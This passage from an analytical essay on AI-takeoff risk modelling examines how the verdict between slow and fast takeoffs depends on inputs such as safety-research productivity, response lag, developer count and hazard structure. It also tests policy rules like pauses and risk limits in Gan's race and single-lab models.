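Testing inputs one at a time can make a verdict look more robust than it is. When safety productivity is lowered from 0.086 to 0.06, the five-year takeoff still has a lower risk than the six-month one, at 53 percent against 63. Adding a 12-month response lag to the original inputs also leaves it lower, at 67 percent against 69. Making both changes reverses the verdict, with a risk of 73 percent for the five-year takeoff and 69 percent for the six-month one.

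This is because the break-even value of one input depends on the others. When research is less productive, the danger falls more slowly once the response begins, so people can tolerate less delay beforehand. The break-even lag drops from 14 months to a little over nine.

The number of developers that a slow takeoff can have before it loses its advantage over a fast one changes in the same way. The next table gives the break-even ratio of developers in the five-year takeoff to developers in the six-month one.

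| Safety productivity | No lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.086 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.12 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

If a slower takeoff raises the number of developers from two to three, the ratio is 1.5, and the slow takeoff is safer in only three of the nine cases. In the case with a break-even ratio of 0.9, the slow takeoff would be more dangerous even if no new developers joined. The nine cases aren't equally likely, so counting them doesn't give a probability, but they show that a comfortable margin in a single-input test may be weak evidence for the verdict.

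### When people react to the change

The formula holds everyone's behaviour fixed. But in Gan's model of a race between three labs, each lab chooses how fast to go, and changing an input can change that choice.

Without any safety learning, a month of delay adds risk at every share of computing power the labs might spend on capability research, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. This result applies to steady slowing. In Gan's single-lab model, an early pause lowers risk slightly even without safety learning.

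For more moderate changes, Gan multiplies safety productivity by between 0.75 and 2 while leaving the danger of the AI systems alone.

| Safety productivity, relative to the fitted value | Risk at the original full speed | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 89% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

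More productive research would cut the risk from 86 to 32 percent if the labs kept to their original speed. When they can react, the risk falls only from 89 to 44 percent. The labs speed up because less danger remains for another month of research to remove, so each has less reason to wait. When research productivity is raised above its fitted value, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

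Labs also speed up when research becomes less productive. At three quarters of the fitted value, a racing lab loses more than it gains from any month of delay, so all three labs put as much as they can into capability research. This resembles Bostrom's finding that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. The common rule is still far safer than the race in every row, so these changes affect how much a joint slowdown helps but don't reverse the verdict.

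The commercial prize also has a large effect on risk. The racing risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent if a head start improved a lab's odds of winning half as strongly, and rise to 81 percent if it improved them twice as strongly.

### Lower risk, more state hazard and other takeoff lengths

Gan also refits the race to a full-speed risk of 25 percent. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The value of a month at racing speed, meaning the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, drops from 8.3 percent to 1.7 percent. At a full-speed risk of 5 percent, it is still about 0.3 percent. As in the formula, lower risk makes delay less beneficial but not harmful.

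The split between state and step hazard affects the risk less in Gan's model than in the formula. When Gan raises the state share from a quarter to three quarters of the full-speed hazard, the risk under the common rule rises only from 4.6 to 7.0 percent. The rise is small partly because Gan refits safety productivity each time, so the model still reproduces the AI Futures Project's 75 and 40 percent. Timing probably matters too, because a lab that cuts its research share spends most of the extra months with weak systems, where state hazard is low, while the formula applies the same state hazard in every month.

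The next test lengthens the full-speed takeoff from 9 to 36 months without changing how sensitive the prize is to a head start.

| Full-speed takeoff | Length when labs race | Risk when labs race | Length under a common rule | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 months | 77% | 63 months | 9.8% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 79% | 65 months | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
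| 24 months | 26 months | 70% | 74 months | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 39 months | 66% | 84 months | 3.8% |

The falling figures show that a joint slowdown helps at every length tested. They don't show that a naturally slow takeoff is safer, because Gan refits every row so that the full-speed takeoff carries the same 75 percent risk.

Refitting also explains why labs race harder in a short takeoff. It fits the same total danger into fewer months, so each month at a given capability level is more dangerous and hurrying avoids more danger. At the original research share, an extra month in the 18-month takeoff lowers the danger by 10.8 percent through learning and raises it by 2.6 percent through exposure. In the nine-month takeoff, an extra month lowers it by 11.0 percent and raises it by 6.4 percent. Waiting still reduces the danger overall, but by little more than half as much.

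If a full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition in the model makes labs settle on the 50 percent research share that Gan assumes. The model then can't reproduce its own starting point, which is a different failure from a reversed verdict.

Doubling the takeoff from 18 to 36 months reverses one comparison in Gan's single-lab model. If the productivity of safety research is half its fitted value, the original limit on monthly risk raises the chance of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points in the 18-month takeoff, while the corresponding limit in the 36-month takeoff lowers it by 0.3 points. Both calculations again hold the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

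### Why the order of changes matters

An analyst can test which input matters most by removing the causes of risk one at a time and comparing the results, but the answer can depend on which cause is removed first. The two causes to separate in Gan's race are the commercial prize and each lab's neglect of the harm its own AI could do to its rivals.

Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if done before removing the neglect, but only 39 percent if done afterward.

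A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates needs three times as large a fall in hazard to accept any given loss from waiting, including a worse chance of winning the prize. Removing either cause therefore removes much of the other's effect, so the order matters. The cause removed first is credited with the part of the gap that the two produce together. Averaging the two orders attributes 65 percent of the gap to the prize.

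At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the prize accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if it is removed second. The average is 44 percent, so neglect becomes the larger cause. A policy-maker who saw only the 91 percent figure might focus only on weakening commercial competition. But if AI is less dangerous than Gan's main case assumes, making labs answer for the danger they create could do more.

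The one-developer formula has the same property. In the earlier example, less productive research and a 12-month lag together raise the five-year risk from 42 to 73 percent. The fall in productivity adds 11 percentage points if the analyst changes it first and 6 if the analyst changes it second. An analyst should report both figures, or their average with a note on how far apart they are.

### Changing the structure

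The formula assumes that lessons about weak systems apply fully to strong ones. If those lessons instead become less useful as capability rises, so that what researchers learn at the start keeps only half its value by the end, the five-year risk rises from 42 to 46 percent and the six-month risk from 60 to 62 percent. The five-year takeoff is still less risky, and this reverses only if less than about 3 percent of the early knowledge remains useful. The five-year takeoff can keep its advantage even when much of the early knowledge loses its value, because researchers keep learning until the end.

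Fading matters more for rules that slow AI down late. Gan compares rules under ten versions of safety research, adjusting each rule to cause up to a year of delay and keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent. The table shows how far three of the rules lower the risk, in percentage points. A minus sign means the rule raises it.

| Version of safety research | Fixed shares of computing power | Risk limit | Older models for research |
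|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 59 | 11 | 7 |
| Half as productive | 35 | −21 | −6 |
| Half of early knowledge lost | 47 | −2 | 0 |
| Safety research also advances capability | 59 | −24 | 7 |
| Learning grows with computing power | 71 | 74 | 36 |

Fixed shares lower the risk in all ten versions, by between 15 and 71 points. So does an early pause that moves the capability budget to safety. The risk limit can be the best or the worst of the three rules. It does badly when safety research also advances capability, probably because it moves computing power into safety research just when further progress is most dangerous.

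**Danger that outlasts takeoff.** This assumption can reverse the verdict by itself. In the formula, a fast takeoff has the advantage of ending the state hazard sooner. Suppose the hazard continues after the last milestone and falls only as safety research advances at its usual rate. The state hazard then adds up to h/s whatever the length of takeoff, because people face it from the first month until research removes it. Only the step hazard still depends on speed:

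H = h/s + k × (1 − e^(−sT)) / (sT)

A longer takeoff always lowers the second term, so a slow takeoff is less risky than a fast one as long as research achieves anything at all. With s at 0.02, the original formula gives a 67 percent risk for a six-month takeoff and 80 percent for a five-year one. If the danger continues, the risks are 91 and 88 percent, respectively.

The case for hurrying through a takeoff when safety research is weak therefore assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. That assumption is reasonable if the final system can be trusted to protect people from the other systems, but much less so if weak safety research makes such a system unlikely.

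**Shared hazards.** Extra developers add less danger if their AI systems tend to fail for the same reasons. Without a response lag, three developers in a five-year takeoff are as safe as one in a six-month takeoff if about 65 percent of the hazard is common to all three. With a six-month lag, that share has to be 78 percent.

Countries' hazards can also be linked, if the first country to finish takeoff can end the danger from the other. Gan relies on that assumption in finding that a two-year pause by both countries cuts the risk from 80 to 7 percent. If each country's takeoff continues regardless, the same pause cuts the risk only from 99 to 79 percent. The pause helps either way, but most of its benefit depends on the assumption. Adding the rival country had a stronger effect on two of the domestic rules, turning the risk limit and the older-model rule from helpful to harmful.

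### Ranking the inputs

Ranked by how small a plausible change reverses the verdict between six months and five years, the inputs come out in this order:

1. **Number of developers.** One extra developer is enough if there would otherwise be only one. Going from two to three is enough if responses also take six months, and nobody has data on how many developers a slower takeoff would let in.
2. **Response lag.** Fourteen months reverses the verdict. The Illinois law on frontier AI leaves longer than that between signature and the first required audits.
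3. **Safety productivity.** It has to fall by about half.
4. **Ratio of state to step hazard.** It has to rise to nearly three times its starting value.
5. **Carry-over of knowledge.** Almost all early knowledge has to become useless.
6. **Overall danger of AI.** No change reverses the verdict if AI is the only danger counted.

Safety productivity may still be the most valuable input to measure, because the break-even values for developers and response lag depend on it. Whether danger ends with takeoff is a yes-or-no assumption, so it doesn't fit on the list, but it is worth testing early whenever safety productivity is low.

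The ranking applies only to these models and this comparison. Someone who doubts that the hazard rate is the same for weak and strong systems has the most reason to question the fourth place, given how little the split between state and step hazard matters in Gan's race.

A different question can also produce a different ranking. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends heavily on how much a cut in computing power slows capability research, how much safety researchers learn without dedicated computing power, and how quickly customers' losses mount as they give up more of it. The length of takeoff matters little, and lowering the full-speed risk from 75 to 25 percent doesn't move the point at which the answer changes.
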